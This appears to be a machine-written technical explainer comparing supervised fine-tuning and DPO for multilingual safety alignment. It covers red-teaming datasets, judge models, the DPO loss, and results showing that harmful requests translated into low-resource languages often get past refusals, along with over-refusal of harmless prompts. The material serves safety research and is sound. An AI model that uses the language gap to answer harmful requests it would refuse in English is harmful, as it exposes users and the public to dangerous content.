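# Direct preference optimisation and supervised fine-tuning for multilingual safety alignment

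## Background: unsafe answers outside English and two ways to train against them

Multilingual safety alignment trains language models to decline harmful requests in every language their users write in. Most safety training is in English and only partly carries over to other languages, so a model that declines a request in English may comply with it in Swahili or Yoruba. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two common methods of training against these unsafe answers. Both need harmful prompts with suitable answers in the languages concerned, and such data is scarce.

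### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model is trained in stages. In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. The resulting model can continue a passage in many languages but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer by training it on examples of requests with good answers. Safety training, during or after instruction tuning, adds examples of requests the model should decline.

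A model's ability in each language depends largely on pretraining, because some languages have far more text than others. Researchers call a language high-resource when there is plenty of text to train on and low-resource when there is little, but they draw the line in different places. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, counted Russian, Dutch and Turkish as high-resource and Hausa, Igbo, Maori and Urdu as low-resource. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses three tiers, with English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese at the top, Arabic, Korean and Thai in the middle, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese at the bottom. The labels describe the amount of text available, so Bengali can be low-resource even though it has more than 200 million speakers.

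Safety data is even more unevenly distributed across languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, points out that most alignment methods depend on large annotated datasets and human feedback, which many languages lack. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong and colleagues, 2025), a review of nearly 300 publications, found a language gap in safety research that was still growing.

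In human red-teaming, people write prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a model. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) note in *How I Aligned Your Model* that native speakers are slow and expensive to recruit for such unpleasant work. Human red-teaming therefore rarely covers low-resource languages at scale, although some human-written collections exist, such as the Aya Red-teaming dataset. Machine translation is cheaper but usually keeps the English references, so the translated prompts don't mention local groups or events. Developers might instead ask another language model to write or translate the prompts, but a well-aligned model often refuses to handle harmful text.

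Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers word by word. For safety, those are safe answers to harmful prompts.

DPO trains on preference pairs, each made up of a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the change measured against a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. Developers can also combine DPO with SFT. Neuwinger and colleagues ran SFT first, then DPO on pairs they sampled from the fine-tuned model.

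### The gap in current models

In the broadest recent test, *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) put harmful requests to ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. To isolate the effect of translation, Migone counted only the requests that each model had answered safely in English. Among these, the mean rate of unsafe answers in translation ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

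The failures cluster in certain language families, but so do degenerate translations, which makes the ordering of the families hard to interpret. The figures also don't give a reliable ranking of models. Migone estimated the same quantity using three slightly different ways of conditioning on English safety, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though the answers were the same.

Shen and colleagues reported in early 2024 that 35% of GPT-4's answers to malicious prompts in low-resource languages were harmful, compared with 1% in high-resource languages. However, their figures for the individual low-resource languages average closer to 30%.

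Other 2026 tests found smaller gaps between English and other languages, and sometimes none. Neuwinger and colleagues took 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and translated them into 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, complied with none of the English requests but with 13.7% of the translated ones. Qwen3.5-27B complied with less than 1% of either set. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment, in which Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages.

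*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 a perfect safety score both in English and across the benchmark's four languages. The 12 other models scored an average of 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English, on a scale from 0 to 1. But perfect scores can hide differences between languages, and four languages are few compared with Migone's 79. The two results are compatible, because strong models may have closed the gap on ordinary prompts in a few languages while it remains wide elsewhere.

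The amount of text available in a language is only a rough guide to where a model will fail. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, which Shen and colleagues had classed as high-resource. In the same evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts at about the same rate in every language, but it refused 6.4% of harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and a test with only harmful prompts will miss it.

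### Models that fail more in English

For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers from 61 model configurations in ten languages. They found that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, although English is usually considered the safest language.

A configuration is a model together with its sampling settings, which control how random the output is, so the 22 configurations cover far fewer than 22 models. They are all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. The difference is large for Grok, where 22.0% of English prompts drew an unsafe answer, compared with 12.3% of Bengali prompts. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers to only about 3% of prompts overall, so its reversal is based on few unsafe answers.

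Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on a second benchmark and again found 22 reversals, this time among 53 configurations. The 22 now included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The reversal is evidently not specific to one set of prompts, but which models show it depends on the prompts, and nobody has yet explained the mechanism. Neuwinger and colleagues saw something similar in Llama-3.3-70B, which complied with 13.0% of HarmBench requests in English and 5.3% in translation. Migone's measure could not have detected this because it starts from safe English answers and counts the ones that become unsafe. It therefore excludes any request that a model answers unsafely in English but refuses in Bengali.

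### What a single failure rate mixes together

A low failure rate may mean that the model recognised a harmful request and declined it, or that it did not understand the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o Mini's failure rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, a clear safety gap. Aya 101, an older multilingual model, appeared 35 percentage points safer in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension score in Yoruba was only 0.28 out of 1, so it could well become more dangerous if its Yoruba improved.

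Poor comprehension does not fully explain why Grok appeared safer outside English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's answers, and English still scored 6 to 9 points worse on safety than every low-resource language.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines models' internal states on prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most pairs of model and language, harmful prompts retained less than 10% of the internal signal that accompanies refusal in English. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models represent the harmful meaning but do not connect it to refusal, partly because literal and culturally adapted versions of a prompt produced very similar internal states. That similarity is suggestive, but a model that represented the meaning of both versions poorly could also produce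 it.

Translation is another source of error. In MultiJail, the benchmark behind the 61-configuration study, a prompt about hot-wiring a car was mistranslated in one language as a prompt about warming a car, so answers to it can't be used to measure safety. Native speakers rated 945 of the benchmark's translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and judged 40 poor or unintelligible.

To pull these causes apart, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it serves to estimate a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty from the same exam results. Here the pupil is a model configuration, and a safe answer counts as a correct one. The probability that configuration *j* answers prompt *i* safely in language *L* is

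$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The first bracket contains the model's general safety (θ) and an adjustment for how the model does in the language (δ). The second contains the prompt's difficulty in English (β), the language's general difficulty (γ), and any extra difficulty the prompt has in that language (τ). The multiplier α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

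The last difficulty term, τ, picks out prompts that are harder in a language than that language's general difficulty would predict. By this measure, 44% of the prompts tested were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Bad translations mattered mainly as outliers, with six severe mistranslations among the 50 most extreme values. Mistranslation can therefore ruin individual test items without being the main reason models fail outside English.

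### How researchers score the answers

Studies of this size depend on a judge model, a language model that labels answers as harmful or safe, or chooses the better of two. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on 300 answers, and they agreed on whether an answer was safe in 93% to 97% of cases. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which several governments used more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The judge models differed materially from human experts in several languages, most of all in Telugu and Japanese. Judges can therefore be unreliable even in languages with plenty of text, such as Japanese.

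When a model is given a set of harmful prompts, the harmful rate is the share of its answers that a judge labels harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts on which the model fails. The two are often the same number, but studies differ in how they treat meaningless answers, which are common in languages that a model handles badly. Some count them as failures, while Shen and colleagues removed them from the calculation.

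Suppose, for example, that a model receives 100 harmful prompts in a low-resource language. Before safety training, it gives 40 harmful answers, 40 refusals and 20 strings of nonsense. After training, it gives 10 harmful answers, 50 refusals and 40 strings of nonsense.

| Treatment of nonsense | Before | After | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in the total as not harmful | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 75% |
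| Left out of the total | 50% | 16.7% | 33.3 points | 67% |
| Counted as failure | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 17% |

The absolute reduction is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points. The relative reduction is that difference as a share of the starting rate. A model that went from 4% to 1% would also have a relative reduction of 75%, though only three answers in a hundred would have changed. Writers in this field switch between the two measures. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), a vendor's account of tests in low-resource languages, reports increases in unsafe answers of up to 25 percentage points and, in some cases, of four to five times the English rate. Readers cannot tell which increase is larger without the starting rate, although the second sounds far worse.

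A safety score may also miss a change in the language of the reply. For example, an English refusal to a Polish prompt is of limited use to someone who reads no English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) argues for reporting language consistency (how often the model replies in the language of the prompt) alongside ASR.

For ordinary prompts, the usual measure of quality is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's. Ties aside, 50% means training made no overall difference to quality, and anything lower means it made the answers worse. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) instead counts how often the judge prefers the model without safety training, to estimate how much that training lowers answer quality. The loss in quality was uneven across languages, even between models with nearly identical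 refusal rates.

A comparison of SFT and DPO first has to measure how much each method reduces harmful answers in the languages it trains on. It also has to test whether the improvement extends to languages absent from the training data, since nobody will collect safety data for every language. Finally, it has to measure how much general performance, if any, the model loses.

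## How red-teaming prompts become training data

A fair comparison of SFT and DPO requires both methods to learn from the same prompts and answers. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) built a training set that meets this condition, starting from Aya Red-teaming, a collection of harmful prompts written by native speakers of eight languages.

### Writing the prompts

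The researchers paid speakers of English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino to write prompts in nine categories of harm, including hate speech, self-harm and profanity. The collection has 7,419 prompts, with between 782 and 1,009 in each language. The writers also recorded their dialect, translated each prompt into English without Google Translate, and marked every category of harm that applied.

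Finally, they labelled each harm as global or local. People everywhere recognise a global harm, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. A local harm depends on a particular culture, history or language. The guidelines give the example of a mother who calls her baby a little monkey, which is affectionate in some languages but very offensive in Persian. The guidelines also class a question about how to consume marijuana as local, because many countries allow its use.

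Overall, 66% of the prompts are labelled global and 34% local. The local share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. Some of that variation may come from how writers applied the labels rather than from the languages, since many earlier submissions were mislabelled, according to the guidelines.

### Turning seeds into pairs

Aakanksha and colleagues considered the collection too small for SFT, and DPO also needs two answers for every prompt, so they used a small part of the collection to generate more data. Their experiments leave out Serbian and Filipino because the model they planned to train, the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, supports only the other six languages.

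The seeds were 100 prompts from each language, 50 global and 50 local. Command R+, a multilingual model from Cohere, rephrased the seeds and wrote alternatives to them. Command R+ and the larger, 35-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 then each answered every new prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. This produced 5,457 safety examples. If all of these come from the six languages in the experiments, each seed produced about nine examples on average.

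Native speakers contributed less to the training data than the size of the collection suggests, because the data started from about 600 of their prompts and a model wrote the new prompts and all of the answers. The rephrasing may also have upset the even split between global and local seeds. When Aakanksha and colleagues discuss their results, they mention a larger amount of global harm in the training data as a possible explanation, which would require Command R+ to have produced more usable variants of the global seeds.

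Other developers can't copy the method exactly, because Cohere's terms of use forbid training other models on the output of Command R+, and the researchers needed a special exception. Others would need a different model that writes well in all the languages and doesn't refuse to rephrase harmful prompts.

### One prompt, two kinds of record

The collection's own example of the profanity category is a request for some filthy jokes. Suppose this prompt was one of the English seeds, and that Command R+ rephrased it as "Do you know any dirty jokes?" One model declines to tell obscene jokes and offers a clean one. The other tells three obscene jokes. GPT-4 prefers the first answer. (The rephrasing and the answers are invented for illustration.) The two training methods then receive these records:

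| Part of the record | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Do you know any dirty jokes? | Do you know any dirty jokes? |
| Preferred answer | Declines, then tells a clean joke | Declines, then tells a clean joke |
| Rejected answer | None | Tells three obscene jokes |

The methods share their prompts and preferred answers, but only DPO sees the obscene jokes, which give it extra information about what to avoid.

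### Why a preferred answer can still be unsafe

GPT-4's label only compares the two answers. If both models had told obscene jokes, GPT-4 would still have had to choose one set, and the milder or funnier one would have become the preferred answer. SFT would then have trained the model to tell those jokes, and DPO would have trained it to favour them over the rejected set.

In the pairwise comparison that Aakanksha and colleagues describe, GPT-4 is instructed to judge two answers by general preference rather than safety, and may declare a tie. A fluent, detailed harmful answer could therefore beat a clumsy refusal.

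If each model answered 20% of the prompts harmfully, and their failures were unrelated, both would answer harmfully on 4% of them, or about 218 of the 5,457. In practice, a prompt that gets a harmful answer from one model is more likely to get one from the other, so the number could be higher.

In the opposite case, both responses in a pair are good refusals. Such a pair provides a sound example for SFT but very little safety signal for DPO, because the responses differ only in matters such as tone and length.

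As a control, the researchers also ran SFT on answers picked at random from each pair instead of the ones GPT-4 preferred. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 21.0% of test prompts, compared with 13.6% after SFT on the preferred answers and 31.3% before any of this training. GPT-4's choices clearly helped, but the improvement from random picks suggests that many of the rejected answers were also reasonably safe. The ordinary requests that made up most of the training data in that experiment may also have contributed.

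### Adding ordinary requests

A model trained only on harmful prompts may get worse at everything else, so the researchers also built a general-purpose set. They started from UltraFeedback Binarized, an English collection of 61,135 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They sampled 10,000 of these and translated them into the other languages with NLLB-3.3B, an open translation model.

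Translated answers often sound stilted, and a model trained on them can pick up that style. To limit this, the researchers kept only the translation of the preferred answer. Command R+ wrote a second answer directly in each language, and GPT-4 again chose between the two.

GPT-4 preferred the fresh answer in 80% of the Spanish pairs, 74% of the French and Russian ones and 64% of the Arabic ones, but only 43% of the Hindi ones. More than half of the preferred Hindi answers are therefore machine translations, so SFT on the Hindi data still trains the model on a good deal of translated text. These percentages don't measure translation quality alone, because the competing answers also came from different models. The study's overall figure of 56% is misleadingly low. The five languages average 67%, and counting English, where there was nothing to translate, as zero lowers the average to 56%.

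Aakanksha and colleagues combined the safety and general-purpose sets in three mixtures, which they named after the safety share:

| Mixture | Safety examples | General-purpose examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% safety | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 15% safety | 5,457 | 30,000 | 35,457 |
| 100% safety | 5,457 | 0 | 5,457 |

The mixtures differ in total size as well as in safety share. The largest has eleven times as many examples as the smallest. The researchers used batches of 128 for DPO, so one pass through the data takes 43 model updates for the 100% mixture, 277 for the 15% mixture and 469 for the 0% mixture.

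Going from 0% to 15% adds the safety examples but also removes half of the general-purpose ones, so a change in general performance could come from either. The step from 100% to 15% is easier to interpret because the number of safety examples stays the same and the only addition is 30,000 ordinary requests, along with the longer training they bring.

### RefusEU: a refusal in every pair

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* introduced RefusEU, a dataset of preference pairs in 12 European languages, including English, German, Latvian and Slovenian. The preferred answer is always a refusal, which rules out unsafe preferred answers as far as possible.

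A language model wrote the prompts from combinations of 14 categories of crime and ten styles, such as slang or role play. The prompts were meant to be unsafe, but how often they were depended on the model. In a trial with 500 prompts per language, 97% of Mistral-Small-24B's Polish prompts were unsafe, compared with 39% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama's rate was higher in English, at 74%.

The researchers kept a prompt only if two safety classifiers both labelled it unsafe. Llama-3.1-70B, instructed to refuse and explain why, wrote the preferred answers. The rejected answers came from a model that had been modified to stop refusing. The researchers kept a pair if both classifiers rated the preferred answer safe and at least one rated the rejected answer unsafe. The process began with more than 100,000 generated prompts per language and ended with a little over 4,000 pairs.

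A researcher then checked 100 pairs in each language, working from machine translations into English. All 1,200 preferred answers were safe refusals, but on average only 81% of the rejected answers were actually dangerous, ranging from 57% in German to 96% in Polish. NASK, the Polish research institute where two of the paper's three researchers work, reports on its project page that the audit confirmed 100% accuracy, but this is true only of the preferred answers.

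In roughly one pair out of five, DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to a harmless answer. Nearly all the prompts in these pairs were dangerous, so refusing them is still acceptable. However, RefusEU contains no harmless prompts, so a model trained on it alone has no examples where answering is right. The Aya mixtures include such examples in their general-purpose data.

RefusEU's training data is also uneven across kinds of harm. Each language has 350 training pairs in each of five categories, including violent crime, but only 48 on hate and 35 on suicide and self-harm. The test set has 100 prompts in every category, so an average score weights all categories equally even though some have up to ten times as many training pairs as others.

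### Answers to order, and what they cost

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* compares its own method with SFT and DPO. To create training data for SFT and DPO, it took prompts from XSafety, a multilingual collection with 2,800 prompts per language. It instructed GPT-4o to write two answers in the language of each prompt: a safe one that politely refused if the question was malicious, and an unsafe one that went along with the harmful intent. The SFT run used only the safe answers.

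If GPT-4o followed its instructions, the two answers in each pair differ clearly in safety. But GPT-4o is trained not to write unsafe answers, so it may produce softened versions. Unsafe answers written on request may also differ from the mistakes that the model being trained would make on its own. The rejected answers in the Aya data are more natural in this respect, since they come from models that were simply answering the prompt.

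The study, which trained models on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, puts the cost of the answers at $650 for SFT and $1,200 for preference data. If it used every XSafety prompt in these four languages, that is about 6 cents per prompt for SFT data and 11 cents for preference data. A developer who has already paid for preference pairs gets the SFT data free, because the preferred answer in each pair can be used for SFT.

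These sums are small next to the cost of training a model, but they exclude the most expensive part, which is translating and checking the prompts. XSafety's prompts had already been translated by machine and proofread twice by professionals. The cost also grows with each new language, so the study proposes a method that needs no written answers.

*MPO* (2025), which describes another training method for multilingual safety, builds its training data more cheaply. The model to be trained refuses each harmful English prompt from PKU-SafeRLHF, an existing safety dataset. Its refusal becomes the preferred answer, and the rejected answer comes from the dataset. Google Translate then translates the prompt and both answers into the other languages. The aim is to train the model on text it would itself produce, but only the English refusals meet this aim, because those in other languages are machine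 translations.

### Native writing against translation

Building datasets by hand and translating them automatically are both common. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 papers on the subject and cites ten datasets built entirely by hand, including Aya Red-teaming, and eight that rely on automatic translation alone. Neither approach has been used for many of the languages with the least text. Of the datasets in the review, 90% include at least one language from the best-resourced of six classes, and 8% include one from the lowest class.

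One advantage of translation is that every language gets the same prompts. Native writers differ in how extreme their prompts are, so a model might look safer in Arabic than in French only because the Arabic writers wrote milder prompts. For this reason, Aakanksha and colleagues made a second test set by translating the English prompts into the other five languages. Native writing can also involve some machine conversion. The Hindi writers had used the Latin alphabet, and the researchers used Google Translate to put their prompts into Hindi script.

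Developers can catch translation errors by paying native speakers to check machine translations, which costs less than having them write everything. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), native speakers read all 440 machine-translated test prompts in their language and rewrote any that had changed meaning. For the 1,000 training prompts, they checked a 10% sample. This is a sensible way to divide a limited budget, because one bad test prompt affects the result directly, while one bad training example is diluted among many others.

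Checking doesn't supply the missing local references, though. *Multi-SFT* (2026), a collection of multilingual training data, therefore uses English prompts only as a starting point for Italian and German. A model wrote culturally appropriate questions in each language and then safe answers, and language experts reviewed the results. The data has no rejected answers, so it suits SFT but not DPO.

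Neuwinger and colleagues built MSafeTemp, a set of more than a million prompts for training and testing. They replaced the harmful words in an English prompt with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance, and had a model translate the remaining text, which it is less likely to refuse. The model then filled the blanks in three ways: with generic harmful terms, with local groups, places or events, and with harmless terms. The harmless versions look dangerous but deserve an answer, and RefusEU has no prompts of this kind.

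This design allows a direct comparison of translated and localised test prompts. The localised prompts were no harder overall, and on HarmBench prompts they lowered the attack success rate for five of seven leading models. But when only the filled-in terms changed, just 40% to 45% of the requests that succeeded against a model in either version did so in both. Testing with translated prompts alone therefore misses a substantial share of a model's failures, even if it gives about the right failure rate.

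Native speakers with expertise in safety rated the MSafeTemp prompts at 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. When they disagreed with a harmless label, it was often because the softened prompt still seemed harmful to them. Training on such prompts as harmless examples could teach a model to answer some requests that native speakers would want it to decline. The ratings cover 11 languages, with one or two raters for each, so they are only a first check.

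Generated local prompts are also limited by the information the generating model has about a place. MSafeTemp relies on a model's summaries of each culture, which are likely to be least detailed for the languages with the least text. Native writers are most valuable for those languages, and a few hundred of their prompts can be very useful as seeds and test items.

### When training and test prompts share a source

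If a test contains prompts that closely resemble the training data, a model can do well on it by learning those prompts rather than learning to recognise harm. The studies separate the two in different ways:

| Study | Training prompts | Test prompts | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aakanksha and colleagues | Variants of 100 seeds per language | Aya Red-teaming | By prompt, within one collection |
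| *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* | 2,889 per language | 1,400 per language | By groups of style and category, within one collection |
| Neuwinger and colleagues, first test | Variants of 2,000 WildGuardMix seeds | Variants of 500 other WildGuardMix seeds | By seed, within one collection |
| Neuwinger and colleagues, second test | Variants of 2,000 WildGuardMix seeds | Variants of 200 HarmBench seeds | Different collections |
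| *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* | XSafety | MultiJail and PKU-SafeRLHF | Different collections |

The training prompts in the Aya study are rephrasings of prompts from the test collection. Aakanksha and colleagues describe one test set as the unaltered Aya prompts, but elsewhere they say the test data was held out from training. If the original prompts had stayed in the test set, about 11% of the test prompts in the six languages would have had rephrased versions in the training data.

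Judging by the published figures, the researchers appear to have removed the seeds, at least from the translated test. Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 37.20% of the test prompts in English, 26.94% in Hindi and 29.99% in Arabic, which correspond to 330, 239 and 266 answers out of 887. That total is the 987 English prompts minus the 100 seeds, and the rates for the other three languages also fit it. Five of the six rates would be impossible if the test had included all 987 prompts.

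Removing the seeds prevents exact repeats, but near-duplicates can remain. The same group of people wrote around 900 prompts per language from a list of nine categories, and two writers may well have asked for obscene jokes in slightly different words. RefusEU has a similar weakness because one procedure generated both its training and its test prompts, and all 14 categories of crime appear in both.

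Neuwinger and colleagues tested the same trained models on held-out seeds from WildGuardMix, the source of their training seeds, and on HarmBench, a separate collection. Their results give a rough idea of how much a shared source matters. For the three models that started with attack success rates above 10% on both tests, SFT and DPO reduced the rate by 92% to 95% on WildGuardMix and by 86% to 87% on HarmBench. A shared source may therefore make training look somewhat more effective than it is, but most of the improvement carried over to HarmBench. Part of the difference could also come from the type of prompt, as HarmBench consists of direct requests and WildGuardMix of more elaborate attempts to get round a refusal.

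Small changes in wording can also affect whether a prompt breaks a model. Neuwinger and colleagues filled the blanks in the same templates with several sets of terms and found that testing only one set would have missed about half of the templates that could break a model. A test with reworded prompts is therefore still informative, even if it is easier than one with prompts from a new source.

Some developers now use Aya Red-teaming only as an outside test. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a culturally adapted dataset in nine languages for training a safety classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The researchers tested the classifier on a held-out part of their own data and on several other collections, including the Aya prompts in the five languages that both datasets share.

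A shared source for training and test prompts is less of a problem for comparing SFT and DPO than for measuring the size of either effect. Both methods train on the same prompts in the Aya study, so any resemblance to the test prompts helps both. Their ranking would be wrong only if one method benefited more from that resemblance, for example because SFT learns its answers word by word.

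## What each method trains the model to do

SFT and DPO both change how likely a model is to give particular answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. The two methods calculate the loss differently, so they can change the same model in different ways even when they use the same prompts and preferred answers.

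### SFT raises the preferred answer

For a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *y₊*, the SFT loss is minus the log probability of that answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x) = -\sum_k \log \pi_\theta(y_{+,k} \mid x,\, y_{+,<k})$$

Here π_θ denotes the probabilities assigned by the model being trained, and *k* counts the answer's tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm (natural, here and below) turns that product into a sum.

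Suppose a refusal starts with the tokens "I", "can't" and "help", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. They add 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11 to the loss, for a total of 1.02. The first token accounts for two thirds of this, so raising its probability can reduce the loss most. The probabilities at each step add up to 1, so a higher probability for "I" leaves less to share among the other possible first tokens, including "Sure".

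SFT gives no extra weight to the words that express the refusal. If an answer uses ten tokens to decline to tell obscene jokes and then ninety to tell a clean joke, most of the loss may come from the clean joke. The model learns the style and length of the preferred answers along with their caution.

### DPO compares two answers

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO as a shortcut for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers, then train the language model to write answers with high scores. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, connects the scores to people's preferences:

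$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function σ again turns any number into a probability, and *r* is the score, or reward. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being the preferred one. An answer one point ahead has a 73% chance.

A language model trained only to score well may drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model, π_ref:

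$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution to this problem has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

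It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. *Z(x)* is whatever number makes the results add up to 1. Calculating it would mean adding up every possible answer, but DPO avoids this. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's in the Bradley-Terry formula. Putting the model in training in place of π\*, and taking minus the log probability of the recorded preference, gives the DPO loss:

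$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big), \qquad \Delta_\pm = \log \pi_\theta(y_\pm \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_\pm \mid x)$$

Here Δ₊ is the change in the preferred answer's log probability since training began, and Δ₋ is the same change for the rejected answer, *y₋*. The difference between them, multiplied by β, is the scaled margin. The loss uses only the probabilities of the model in training and the reference model, so developers need no separate reward model.

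### Beta and the weight on each pair

A larger β means a heavier penalty, so the model stays closer to the reference. β has the same effect in the loss. For the model to assign a 90% probability to the preferred answer being better, the scaled margin must reach 2.2. This requires the log probabilities of the two answers to move apart by 4.4 when β is 0.5, and by 22 when β is 0.1.

During training, each pair raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to β times σ(−margin). The model starts out identical to the reference, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a σ(−margin) of 0.5. This factor falls to 0.38 when the margin reaches 0.5, and rises to 0.62 if the pair moves in the wrong direction, to a margin of −0.5. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs the model has not yet learned. Rafailov and colleagues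 found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

The margin measures only change since the start of training, so a harmful request that the model already refuses reliably starts with the same weight as one that it answers in full.

### How the loss can fall while the safe answer becomes less likely

Suppose β is 0.1 and a preference pair consists of a refusal and a harmful answer. The following table compares two ways training could change their log probabilities.

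| | Start | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the refusal's log probability | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Change in the harmful answer's log probability | 0 | −3 | −7 |
| Difference between the changes | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Scaled margin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Change in SFT loss | 0 | −2 | +2 |

DPO assigns the two cases the same loss, even though the refusal becomes 7.4 times as likely in case A and 7.4 times less likely in case B. The SFT loss would increase in case B.

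A fall of 2 in a refusal's log-probability may be hard to notice, because spread over 100 tokens it lowers each token's probability by only about 2%. Long rejected answers also make it easy to reduce the DPO loss without improving the refusal. Lowering the probability of each token in a 500-token harmful answer by 1% is enough to reach a margin of 0.5 with no change to the refusal. *MPO* points out that harmful answers are often longer than refusals because they contain specific details.

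*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred answers become less likely on average even though the loss falls. The paper calls displacement benign if the lost probability goes to other answers that are just as good, such as a differently worded refusal, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers.

They first demonstrated this with one-word answers, by training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" in reply to a single prompt. The average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and within five training steps the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 0.40. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to other spellings of "no", so the reversal was temporary in this case. But a developer who stopped training early would have had a model more likely than before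 to say the opposite of what was intended.

### An experiment in which DPO reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. They trained on 85% of a set of 435 unsafe English prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and tested on the rest. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. A judge model identified the refusals, which were always preferred to answers that complied. When both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them.

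After one pass of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates dropped by similar amounts on the test prompts. The training was meant only to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

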